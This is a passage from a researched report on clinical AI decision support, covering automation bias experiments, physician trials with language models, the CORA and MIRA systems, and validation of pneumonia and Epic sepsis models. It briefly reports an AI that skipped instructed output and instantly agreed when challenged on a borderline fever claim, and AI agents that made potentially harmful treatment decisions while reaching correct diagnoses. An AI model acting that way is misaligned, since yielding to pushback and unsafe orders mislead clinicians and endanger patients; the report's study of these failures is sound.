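Some experiments find that experience gives a clear advantage by that measure. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on brain scans, some of which the AI had wrongly flagged for an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery. Inexperienced readers rated the wrongly flagged scans as clear in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and in 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without it. In Rainey and colleagues' experiment, wrong advice lowered students' performance by 9.6 points and qualified radiographers'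 by 4.3.

By contrast, in the eardrum experiment, wrong advice reduced the accuracy of doctors with at least 11 years of clinical work from 56% to 36%, a slightly larger drop in points than the students' fall from 35% to 17%. These figures contradict Hedman and colleagues' own statement that the most experienced physicians "were not misled by incorrect AI suggestions". With wrong advice, these doctors were still more accurate than the students because they had been more accurate without it. The same could be true of the five very experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment, whose unaided accuracy nobody measured.

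Different kinds of experience may explain part of this disagreement. Hedman and colleagues acknowledge that years in general practice are not the same as years spent diagnosing eardrums, while the aneurysm readers were working on a narrow imaging task. The groups are also tiny, with three readers at each experience level in the aneurysm study.

Even if experience protects people from wrong advice, a hospital can't always have an experienced reader using the software. Cırıl and colleagues note that a general practitioner or resident may be the only doctor reading chest X-rays in a Turkish emergency department at night. Such doctors have the most to gain from correct advice, but some of the experiments suggest that they are also the least able to recognise wrong advice.

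### Explanations and confidence displays

After the mammography experiment, Dratsch suggested safeguards that included showing how confident the system is, teaching users how it reasons, and making users feel accountable for their own decisions, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). The simulated system already gave one kind of explanation, a heatmap that coloured the areas of the image supposedly behind the suggestion, but this did not prevent the errors.

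*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, published in *JAMA* in 2023, is the most direct test of image explanations. Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 American hospital clinicians written cases and chest X-rays of patients with sudden breathing failure. The clinicians judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some saw advice from a standard model and some from a deliberately biased one, such as a model that diagnosed pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over.

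Unaided accuracy was 73.0%. The standard model raised it by 2.9 points without explanations and by 4.4 with them. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 with them. The explanations highlighted parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model, so they could have revealed that the biased model was relying on the wrong things. They recovered only about 2 of the 11 lost points, which could be due to chance.

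Heatmaps can even make readers less accurate. Participants in Rainey and colleagues' experiment saw the plain image, then a heatmap, and then the AI's diagnosis with its confidence as a percentage. On examinations that showed injury or disease, accuracy fell from about 66% to 58% after the heatmap and rose to 72% after the diagnosis. A heatmap may draw attention to an area without helping the reader interpret it.

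Explanations in words have the same weakness if the reader can't easily tell a good one from a bad one. The autism software underlined the sentences behind its suggestion and linked them to diagnostic criteria, but Leroy and colleagues still found lower accuracy when the suggestion was wrong. Sánchez adds that explanations computed after a prediction only approximate how the model reached it, and different methods can produce contradictory explanations of the same prediction. A persuasive explanation could therefore increase trust in a wrong answer.

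The evidence on confidence displays is thinner. Rainey and colleagues credit them with some of the improvement in accuracy, but participants always saw the percentage together with the diagnosis, after seeing all the images, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the percentage from that of the diagnosis. A percentage helps only if it tends to be lower when the model is wrong. For one abnormal examination, this AI displayed 99.3% confidence that nothing was wrong. Hedman and colleagues also displayed probabilities, and their participants still followed many of the wrong predictions.

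Advice can change a reader's confidence even when the answer stays the same. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents gave mixed reasons for changing a category, including that the AI had flagged something they had overlooked. When they changed only their confidence, it was mainly because they trusted the AI more than their first judgement. Any confidence they gained without looking at the image again was unjustified.

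### Too much reliance and too little

A joint statement by five radiology societies, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, warns of automation bias and its opposite, algorithmic aversion, in which people reject advice they should have taken. Both can happen in the same experiment.

Hedman and colleagues published enough detail to calculate the two reliance measures. In 322 judgements, the participant was first right and the AI wrong, and participants kept the right answer in 148, so resistance to wrong advice was 46%. In 1,530 judgements, only the AI was right, and they adopted its answer in 784, which makes reliance on correct advice 51%. (The second figure may be too low. The counts imply a final accuracy of 78% on correctly advised photographs, not the reported 83%, and correcting this could raise reliance to as much as 67%.)

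Participants abandoned right answers after wrong advice about half of the time, and kept wrong answers despite correct advice between a third and half of the time. A researcher would report automation bias from the wrong advice alone and aversion from the correct advice alone. Some changes had nothing to do with the AI. When the AI and the participant's first answer were both wrong, the participant still ended up with the right answer in 44 of 455 judgements, presumably because a second look at a difficult photograph can produce a different answer.

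The clearest evidence of too little reliance on AI comes from *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, a 2023 working paper by the economists Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues. They showed professional radiologists chest X-rays with and without an AI's estimated probabilities of disease, and with and without the patient's clinical history. Access to the clinical history improved the radiologists' diagnoses on average, but access to the AI's predictions did not, even though the AI alone was more accurate than most of the radiologists.

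Agarwal and colleagues compared each radiologist's estimate with what an ideal reasoner would conclude from the same evidence, and found that radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight. For example, if a radiologist thinks disease is as likely as not (odds of 1 to 1) and the AI adds independent evidence that multiplies the odds by 9, the probability should rise to 90%. A radiologist who gives that evidence half its proper weight multiplies the odds by 3, the square root of 9, and reaches only 75%.

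The radiologists also mistakenly treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own, which leads to relying on it too much. If both opinions are based on the same shadow on the lung, the AI's opinion adds less new evidence, and the odds should rise by less than a factor of 9. The advice improved diagnoses when the AI was confident and made them worse when it was uncertain. Because radiologists combined the two sources so poorly, Agarwal and colleagues concluded that it would usually be better to give a case either to a radiologist or to the AI than to have a radiologist use the AI's advice.

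This helps explain why the experiments seem to disagree. Dratsch and colleagues tested whether readers gave the right category when the suggestion was wrong, and most did not. Agarwal and colleagues tested whether radiologists made full use of a prediction, which is a much higher standard. People can fall short of it and still be misled by particular errors.

The timing of the AI's suggestion probably matters too. Hedman's and Rainey's participants gave their own opinion before seeing the suggestion, which encourages people to stick to their first opinion, while the mammography readers had the suggestion from the start.

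The tendency to follow wrong advice may have little to do with whether it comes from a machine. Sánchez cites an experiment that gave physicians the same incorrect advice, presented as coming from either an AI or a human expert. The advice reduced their diagnostic accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. If the source matters little, making clinicians more suspicious of AI in general would not solve the problem, because they would also reject more correct advice.

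### Real stakes, real error rates and time

The newer experiments suggest roughly how often software can be wrong before its advice does more harm than good. In the eardrum experiment, correct advice raised accuracy by 16 points and wrong advice lowered it by 16, so readers would benefit as long as the AI was right more than half the time. Based on the limb X-ray figures, the AI could be wrong nearly three times in four before its advice did more harm than good. Both limits are higher than the one in three suggested by Lyell and colleagues' prescribing experiment, and all three assume that people's response to advice doesn't change with the error rate.

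Software in clinical use should be well inside these limits, and readers seem to benefit when researchers test a real tool with its own errors instead of planted ones. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* used an approved mammography AI on 150 examinations, half of them with cancer. Readers were better at telling which examinations showed cancer when they had the AI's scores. This is compatible with the planted-error experiments, because correct advice can help more often than wrong advice harms.

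It is less clear whether doctors resist wrong advice better when a patient's health depends on it. They have more reason to be careful than volunteers in an experiment, but less time. *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* offers a rare comparison from ordinary practice. Among 988 patients in Swedish primary care whom an ECG machine had diagnosed with one of these two irregular heart rhythms, the machine was wrong about 89 (9%). Doctors failed to correct 36 of these errors, and 12 patients received blood-thinning treatment they should not have had.

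The Swedish doctors therefore caught about 60% of the errors, a higher share than even the most experienced mammography readers did. This difference can't be attributed to real stakes because the tasks are too different, since a doctor can check a rhythm on the tracing in front of them. The study also relied on what doctors had written in the records. It does show that doctors still miss errors when the error rate is fairly low and the consequences are real.

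Learning is especially hard to study in a single session. Rainey and colleagues' participants rated their trust in AI from 0 to 5, and after only three examinations it had fallen from 4.1 to 3.4 among students and from 3.9 to 3.2 among radiographers. When an AI is wrong in 9 of 21 cases, people see many errors they can learn from. If it is wrong once in a hundred, they could take months to learn the same lesson, and by then they may have stopped checking its advice. They may instead have learned to recognise its mistakes, but none of these experiments ran long enough to find out.

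## Experiments with physicians using language models on written cases

Language models give their advice in prose, which is harder to check than a mark on a scan. Researchers test how well physicians use this advice by giving them vignettes, which are written summaries of a patient's history, examination and test results. The physicians work out a diagnosis and a plan, some with a language model's help, and graders usually score the answers without knowing who had help.

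### GPT-4 as an optional extra

The best-known of these trials took place in November and December 2023 and used GPT-4, which is now several generations old. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six vignettes. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sites and search engines, and the other half could use only the sites and search engines. The vignettes described real patients and had never been public, so GPT-4 can't have learned the answers in training.

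For each case, participants named three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each, chose the most likely and proposed up to three next steps. Graders gave points for every part. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The adjusted difference was 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval, −4 to 8). As Sánchez points out, that range rules out a large benefit but not a modest one.

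When the researchers gave GPT-4 the same cases with no physician involved, it did surprisingly well. Its median score was 92%, and the analysis estimated that it scored 16 points higher than the physicians who had no access to it. This estimate rests on only 18 GPT-4 answers (three attempts at six cases), and its confidence interval runs from 2 to 30 points. The scoring may also have favoured GPT-4, because it gave points for listing every relevant finding. GPT-4 can do this in seconds, while a physician with an hour for six cases has to ration the effort.

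Goh and colleagues suspect that prompting explains why so little of GPT-4's advantage reached the physicians who used it. The researchers had refined their prompt over several rounds, while participants wrote their own, and 14 of the 50 had used the model at most once. If prompting were the main problem, regular users should have gained more than the others. They gained about 5 points and the others gained nothing, but the groups were too small to rule out chance. Physicians may also have stuck to their first idea or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it, but the trial did not test any of these explanations.

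### A workflow that compares two opinions

Everett, Bunning and colleagues followed up on the disappointing result in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026). They used the same vignettes and scoring scheme with 70 other physicians, but gave them GPT-4 with a long system prompt instead of plain ChatGPT. The physician and the model each analysed the case, and the model then tabulated where they agreed and disagreed, with a short critique of each diagnosis. One group saw the model's analysis before answering. The other answered first, then saw the analysis and could revise.

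Physicians scored 85% when the AI went first and 82% when it went second, compared with 75% using conventional resources. Neither assisted group did better than the AI alone, which averaged 87%. The paper's abstract gives 90% for the AI alone, apparently the median of 89.5% rounded up.

The 75% comes from the first answers of the physicians who saw the AI second. Their improvement to 82% therefore includes anything they would have gained from a second look at the case without AI. The 85% doesn't have this problem, because the physicians in that group used the AI from the start and the researchers assigned the groups at random.

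Everett and colleagues credit the workflow rather than a better model, since GPT-4 alone scored about the same in both trials. That is plausible, but the participants' experience and instructions also differed. In the earlier trial, 16% of participants had never used a language model, while in the later one 9% had never used generative AI. A facilitator also showed the later group how to paste the entire vignette into the system. This may have helped as much as the table did, because a model can't use findings that the physician leaves out.

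The benefit was greatest for the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the answer that would affect a patient most directly. Among physicians who saw the AI second, scores on these parts rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 (8%). Physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher on these parts than those who saw it second.

That advantage is compatible with the evidence on automation bias. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes an experiment in which clinicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own view. If a model scores 87% and a physician 75%, deferring to the model will usually raise the physician's score. Everett and colleagues planted no errors, so their trial can't show what happens to the AI-first group when the model is badly wrong. The AI-second group also had less to gain, since the model often repeated the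 diagnoses the physician had already typed in.

The AI did not always follow its instructions. In 10% of the cases where it went second, it left out the table comparing the two opinions. It also told one participant that a patient had a fever when the temperature was 99.6°F (37.6°C), slightly below the usual threshold. When the participant objected, the AI immediately agreed.

### Treatment decisions

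GPT-4 did better from the start in trials of patient management than in trials of diagnosis. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 physicians worked through five cases, and half of the physicians used GPT-4. According to Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) in *AI Consilium*, those with GPT-4 scored higher but took longer. They again did no better than GPT-4 alone.

*Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) describes a smaller experiment on chest pain. Fifty physicians watched a video of an actor describing symptoms and answered four multiple-choice questions. Half saw a white man and half saw a Black woman, both following the same script. After GPT-4's advice, accuracy rose from 47% to 65% in the first group and from 63% to 80% in the second, so the advice helped both groups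 about equally. On the most urgent question, only 12% of physicians initially chose the correct answer, which was to give aspirin and send the patient to the emergency department.

The experiment had no group of physicians who reconsidered their answers without AI. GPT-4 also had an advantage, because the researchers gave it a written description of the abnormality on the heart tracing, while physicians had to spot it on the image. The researchers doubt that this mattered, since the patient's risk category was the same either way. When they repeated the prompts in May 2024, GPT-4 sometimes recommended a stress test within two or three days instead of a visit to the emergency department, which is the kind of change a locked model is meant to prevent.

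### Wrong diagnoses planted in ChatGPT's advice

These trials all used the model's own answers, which were mostly good. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, *NEJM AI*, 2026) reports a trial in which the researchers deliberately added errors to the answers, as others had done earlier with mammograms and heart tracings. The trial ran in Pakistan between June and August 2025. Its 44 participants had all completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

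Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes. One group could consult ChatGPT-4o's unaltered recommendations, while the other could consult recommendations with deliberate, clinically significant errors in three of the six cases. Reading the recommendations was optional, and about 70% of participants in each group read them, NEJM Clinician reports.

Physicians given sound advice scored 84.9%, and those given advice with planted errors scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% of cases with erroneous advice, an adjusted difference of about 18 percentage points.

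These averages cover all six cases, although only three contained errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, first-choice accuracy on the cases with errors was about 62%, nearly 29 percentage points lower than with sound advice. The effect on physicians who read the wrong advice was probably larger, since some participants ignored ChatGPT.

But only part of this drop is harm from the wrong advice. Physicians who received a wrong recommendation also missed out on a right one, and the trial had no group working without AI to separate the two effects. If the physicians would have diagnosed 75% of the affected cases correctly by themselves, about half of the 29 points would be help they never received, and the other half would be damage from the wrong advice. The registered protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, treats a larger gap in scores as stronger automation bias, without separating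 the two.

Because everyone in the trial had taken the course, it also can't show whether training reduces the problem. It does show that much of the problem remains after 20 hours of training, and Goh and colleagues say that health systems often provide chatbots with little or no training in how to use them.

### Warning lights from other models

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 preprint, describes a trial of one remedy for automation bias. Seventy-two physicians with AI training worked on six vignettes with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice again contained deliberate errors in three cases. The control group saw only the advice. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests and a rating of each recommendation, shown as a number and a traffic-light colour. The researchers averaged results from three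 language models of different families to produce this rating.

Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This gain is about half the 14-point drop that planted errors caused in the earlier trial, but the comparison is rough because the two trials used different models.

The researchers call the cues a nudge, but the traffic light gives physicians new evidence about which recommendations are wrong, as well as reminding them to be careful. No group in the trial saw only the traffic light or only the benchmark figure, so the results don't show how much each cue contributed to the benefit.

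Planted errors may also make the traffic light look more reliable than it would be in a hospital. The experimenters put the errors into the advice themselves, so there was no particular reason for the three other models to share them. When ChatGPT makes a mistake of its own, other models trained on much the same medical text may make it too. The light would then be green, and a physician who had learned to trust it could be worse off than one with no light.

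### Answers with citations from a closed collection

Citations can also expose a wrong answer, because the physician can read the passage behind it. Chanda and colleagues tested how physicians use citations with CORA, a dermatology system based on retrieval-augmented generation. CORA follows the contained design fairly closely. It answers from a fixed collection, and the researchers chose an open model, Llama-4 Scout, to write the answers because a hospital could run it on its own machines and keep the version fixed.

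The collection for this experiment consisted of 72 European guidelines and a standard dermatology textbook. CORA answers a question in five steps:

1. A language model plans the search and may split the question into two or three parts.
2. The search finds the 50 passages closest in meaning.
3. The same model judges whether these passages contain enough to answer the question. If they don't, it rewrites the query to fill the gap and searches again, for up to three rounds in all.
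4. A separate ranking model selects the ten best passages.
5. Llama-4 Scout answers from those passages and lists the ones it used.

(The model that ran the searches was on an outside company's service, so the experimental version was not entirely local.)

The search often failed. Of the 4,855 multiple-choice questions Chanda and colleagues started with, only 2,207 (45.5%) passed the check in step 3, and they evaluated CORA on those alone. Retrieval helped weak models much more than strong ones, raising the score of Google's Gemma 3 from 76.9% to 85.5% but GPT-5's only from 92.7% to 93.0%. Doctors in a clinic would also ask questions that the collection can't answer, and the experiment doesn't show how CORA would handle those.

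Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 of the questions alone. After each answer, they saw CORA's choice and the passages it cited, and marked whether each passage supported that choice. They could then change their answer. The screen highlighted relevant sentences but hid the names of the guidelines and textbook, so that physicians would judge the text rather than the source's reputation.

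As described earlier, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% over 736 decisions. Thirty-seven physicians improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. Chanda and colleagues caution that their design can't separate CORA's effect from the effect of thinking again. Thinking again probably contributed little, though, because physicians corrected none of their 44 wrong answers in cases where CORA was also wrong.

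Overall, physicians adopted CORA's answer in 64.3% of the cases where only CORA was right, and kept their own answer in 64.6% of the cases where only they were right. These rates depended heavily on the citations.

| Before the advice | What the physician did | At least one citation seemed supportive | No citation seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only CORA right | Adopted CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
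| Only the physician right | Kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians almost always resisted CORA's wrong answers when its citations looked irrelevant, but they gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases where a citation seemed to support the wrong one.

The physicians had good reason to pay attention to the citations, because CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where most raters found a supporting passage and on 65.8% of the rest. But a passage can discuss the right disease and drug without establishing that the answer is correct, and physicians did not reliably notice the difference.

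The resistance figures come from only 48 decisions. Their confidence intervals (17% to 53% and 79% to 100%) are wide but don't overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. It is less certain that the citations caused the difference. Physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, and those already inclined to switch may have read them more generously. To test this, Chanda and colleagues suggest randomly pairing right and wrong answers with passages that prove the answer, merely match its topic or contradict it.

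Even so, the result casts some doubt on the assumption behind the FDA's Criterion 4 that clinicians can judge the basis for advice once they see it. Many of these physicians accepted wrong answers despite having to rate every source.

### CORA's counts in the team accuracy formula

Chanda and colleagues note that physicians with CORA's help were no more accurate than CORA alone. The figures that follow show the size of the gap and where it came from. They are calculated from the researchers' counts and are not results the researchers report.

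CORA and the physician were both right in 473 of the 736 decisions, and only CORA was right in another 171. CORA's own accuracy was therefore 87.5% (644 of 736). As a check, the weighted average of the accuracy figures for questions with and without a supporting citation is also 87.5%.

The formula adds the 473 decisions that physicians and CORA both got right, the 110 in which physicians adopted correct advice and the 31 in which they resisted wrong advice, for a total of 614, or 83.4%. The physicians actually got 608 right, or 82.6%. The formula gives a higher total because it doesn't subtract the six right answers that physicians dropped even though CORA agreed with them.

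Physicians' review thus lowered accuracy by nearly five percentage points compared with accepting every answer CORA gave. Physicians gave up 17 right answers to follow wrong advice, but they turned down 61 correct answers from CORA. Even if they had kept all 48 of the answers on which only they were right, the formula would give just 85.7%. Their suspicion of poorly supported answers didn't help in this sample either, since it saved 23 right answers and lost 33.

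This doesn't mean that CORA should answer dermatology questions unsupervised. The questions were multiple-choice, so CORA only had to pick from a list of answers. They were also questions for which the search had already found enough material, and the physicians could not look anything up elsewhere. Chanda and colleagues also tested CORA on open-ended questions from case reports published in 2025 or later, after the models' training had ended. With Llama 4 writing the answers, CORA got 62.2% right. The two sets of questions aren't directly comparable, but the open-ended ones are closer to clinical practice, where physicians aren't given a list of possible answers.

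### Better than no help, but no better than the AI

Three of these experiments measured physicians without AI, physicians with AI, and the AI alone.

| Experiment | Physicians without AI | Physicians with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 82% or 85% | 87% |
| Chanda and colleagues | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

The first two rows show scores on a grading scheme and the third shows the share of correct answers, so values cannot be compared across rows. The order is the same in each row, however.

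Bokov and colleagues summarise two 2026 meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. In both, clinicians with a language model did better on average than clinicians alone on several measures of diagnosis. The size of the benefit varied with the model, the study design and the type of case. The meta-analyses also found substantial risks of bias in the studies, including publication bias, which arises when researchers or journals leave disappointing results unpublished. The true average benefit is therefore probably smaller than the average in the published studies.

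A hospital deciding whether to require human review needs to know how assisted physicians compare with the AI alone. *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (epocrates, 2026), a synopsis of a *JAMA* article, raises the possibility that supervision sometimes lowers accuracy. The results in the table are consistent with that, at least for vignettes.

Vignettes leave out much of what physicians do. Before anyone can write one, a clinician has to question the patient, decide what to examine and work out which details matter. Goh and colleagues give this as a reason not to treat their result as support for diagnosis without a physician. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes an experiment closer to practice, in which the AI made suggestions by voice while physicians were still gathering information from simulated patients.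 The researchers found signs of overreliance there too.

### MIRA and simulated hospital records

MIRA (Medical Intelligence for Reasoning and Action) is an AI agent that works inside a simulated hospital record system. Its developers tried to test an AI on more of the physician's job. MIRA takes the patient's history, orders tests and plans treatment, choosing from more than 85,000 options across eleven tools, according to The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies*. TU Dresden's *AI agent MIRA supports clinical workflows in electronic health records* (2026) announced that Jakob Kather's team in Dresden published the results in *Nature* in June 2026.

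Researchers tested MIRA on data from more than 500 real emergency department cases, with other AI agents playing the patients. Its diagnostic accuracy across eight conditions, including appendicitis and blood clots in the lung, was 87.1%, compared with 78.1% for a panel of six physicians, according to the Financial Times article *AI medical tools match or surpass doctors for advice*.

The test environment was very strictly contained, since the record system was isolated and none of MIRA's orders could reach a patient. In a working hospital, an agent that ordered tests and drugs without approval for each order would be at level A3 or above on Liu and Liu's autonomy scale.

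MIRA's nine-point lead is good evidence that an AI can out-diagnose physicians on simulated records, but the simulation kept physicians from using some of their strengths. The Next Web's *Two AIs just matched or beat doctors on diagnosis* points out that the patients existed only as text, so physicians couldn't notice that a patient looked pale or winced when moving. The test also covered only eight conditions, a small part of what an emergency department sees. The Next Web adds that the experts behind MIRA don't consider it ready for real medicine. The Decoder notes that MIRA runs on a base model that is already out of date, so a newer version might do better.

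Another 2026 experiment used the records of patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. According to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at* (2026), researchers gave an OpenAI reasoning model the information available at three points between a patient's arrival in the emergency department and admission. Overall, it diagnosed the patients more accurately than two experienced physicians did. Two physicians are a very small comparison group, and the model was reading notes by staff who had already seen the patient.

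*Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a comment in *Nature Medicine*, lists many such comparisons and concludes that they do not establish safety or effectiveness in real care. Establishing those requires studies in working clinics, such as the ones in Kenya and Nigeria.

### A correct diagnosis reached by unsafe steps

An AI can also reach the right diagnosis after recommending something dangerous. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) looked for this by replaying 300 cases in stages. At each stage, an AI system had to choose tests and treatment and decide whether the patient could go home, using only the evidence available by then.

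Seven systems, including GPT-5.6 Sol, worked on 96 cardiology admissions to a Chinese teaching hospital. Among the runs that ended in an acceptable diagnosis, 55.2% included at least one decision that could have caused moderate or severe harm. In most of these failures, the system left out an urgent step or settled on an explanation too early. A smaller set of systems had a rate of 76.2% on American hospital records and 39.6% on a public collection of written cases.

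A language model rated the decisions, and physicians re-rated a sample so that the researchers could correct the rates. All seven systems were AI, so the study didn't measure how often physicians' own decisions would count as harmful on the same scale. The results do show why diagnostic accuracy, the headline result for MIRA, is not enough to judge an agent that also places orders.

Chen and colleagues then tested how well a reviewer's objection corrects errors. They continued each of 150 runs from its first error in different ways. A bare rejection, which told the system only to reconsider, fixed 24.8% of the errors. A detailed correction, which stated the problem, the right action and the reason for it, fixed 73.6%. However, a new potentially unsafe decision followed within the next two stages after 30.2% of the detailed corrections, compared with 19.7% of the bare rejections. A clinician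 who approves an agent's orders would therefore need to know what the right order is and check the next few decisions.

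## How models perform outside the data they were built on

Developers usually build a medical AI on records from one hospital or a few. Because the dataset is fixed, they can hold back some of the patients, count the model's errors on them and repeat the test after every change. But the held-back patients come from the same hospitals as the rest, so a model can score well by learning something true only of those hospitals, such as which X-ray machine the sickest patients go to. External validation, which tests the model on patients or hospitals not used in development, can expose this.

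### Pneumonia models that recognised the hospital

For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained image models on chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and both together. They then tested each model on new patients from these hospitals and from a network of hospitals in Indiana.

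Their measure was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with the disease higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Training data | AUC on new patients from the same source | AUC elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 at Mount Sinai, 0.725 in Indiana |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 at NIH, 0.756 in Indiana |
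| Both | 0.931 | 0.815 in Indiana |

The network trained on both hospitals had by far the highest score, but a good deal of that score came from telling the hospitals apart. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at NIH. A rule that ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, regardless of what their X-rays showed, scored 0.861. Within a single hospital, where telling the hospitals apart doesn't help, the combined network scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH, about the same as the networks trained on one hospital.

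Zech and colleagues also trained a network to name the hospital an X-ray came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. To test whether differences in pneumonia rates caused the problem, they built training sets with the same overall rate but a different balance between the two hospitals. A tenfold difference between the hospitals raised the score on new patients from those hospitals, but the gain did not carry over to Indiana. (The Indiana set had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia, so its scores are imprecise. The falls there for the two single-hospital networks could be due to chance.)

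Networks trained to detect COVID-19 took similar shortcuts. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, they lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from new hospital systems. Models trained on data from a single region also did badly elsewhere. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* found that cropping the images to the lungs did not solve the problem. It suggests that the models may have used clues such as patients lying down because they were too ill to stand, or a machine that the hospital used only on its COVID-19 ward.

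Such a shortcut is of little use even in the hospital where it works, because a score that mostly reflects the patient's ward adds little to what the doctor already knows.

### The Epic sepsis model at Michigan

Epic sells the medical record software that more than half of American hospitals use. It built its first sepsis model, the alarm described earlier, using data from over 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published what they described as the model's first independent validation.

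Epic's sepsis prediction model calculated a score every 15 minutes, and the researchers counted a score of 6 or more as an alarm. They applied the model to 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, or 6.6%. The AUC was 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's own documents, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

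At the sensitivity of 33% and specificity of 83% given earlier, 1,000 stays would divide up as follows.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 22 | 44 | 66 |
| No sepsis | 159 | 775 | 934 |
| Total | 181 | 819 | 1,000 |

Only 22 of the 181 alarms (12%) are true, because patients without sepsis outnumber those with it by 14 to one.

Many of the true alarms also gave clinicians no new information. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, the model flagged 183 who had not received antibiotics promptly, or about 5 in every 1,000 stays. Staff would have had to look into roughly 38 alarms to find one patient whose treatment the alarm might have sped up.

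Some of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures comes from differences in how sepsis was defined. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model developed that way can learn to predict what clinicians have already noticed. The Michigan team excluded scores produced after clinicians had acted.

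Later work supports this explanation. HealthITAnalytics reports that when researchers used only data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture, the model's accuracy was about 53%, close to chance. Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, suspected that some of the model's inputs reflected clinicians' own suspicion of sepsis. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) tested the model in two county emergency departments and found low sensitivity and a median warning time of zero minutes.

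Epic objected that hospitals should tune the model before using it, and that Michigan's threshold was low and suited a team that wanted to flag more possible cases. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms, but the model would have missed more than the two-thirds of cases it already missed. The choice of threshold also can't explain the poor AUC, which is calculated across all thresholds.

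Sepsis may have been unusually hard to predict in Michigan's patients. A study of nine hospitals found that the Epic model did worse where sepsis, cancer and patients with several illnesses were more common, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction tool in 2022. It uses a different kind of model and lets each hospital adjust the parameters to its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 encounters at four American health systems, all of which had made that adjustment. Some of the researchers had also worked on the 2021 study.

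| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity at that score | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new version performed better than the old one at every site, and this time the results were broadly consistent with Epic's own. The old version's AUC on the same patients ranged from 0.65 to 0.84.

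False alarms remain the main problem. At Michigan, the new version would produce about 25 true alarms and 160 false ones per 1,000 encounters, very close to the 2021 figures. It catches a larger share of sepsis cases, but the new study counted fewer patients as having sepsis. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, it would produce about 11 true alarms and 43 false ones per 1,000 encounters.

The 60% also leaves some patients out. Epic advises ignoring scores from the first hour if a blood count isn't back yet, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who already had sepsis by then. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If they count as missed, the alarm catches about 42% of cases there.

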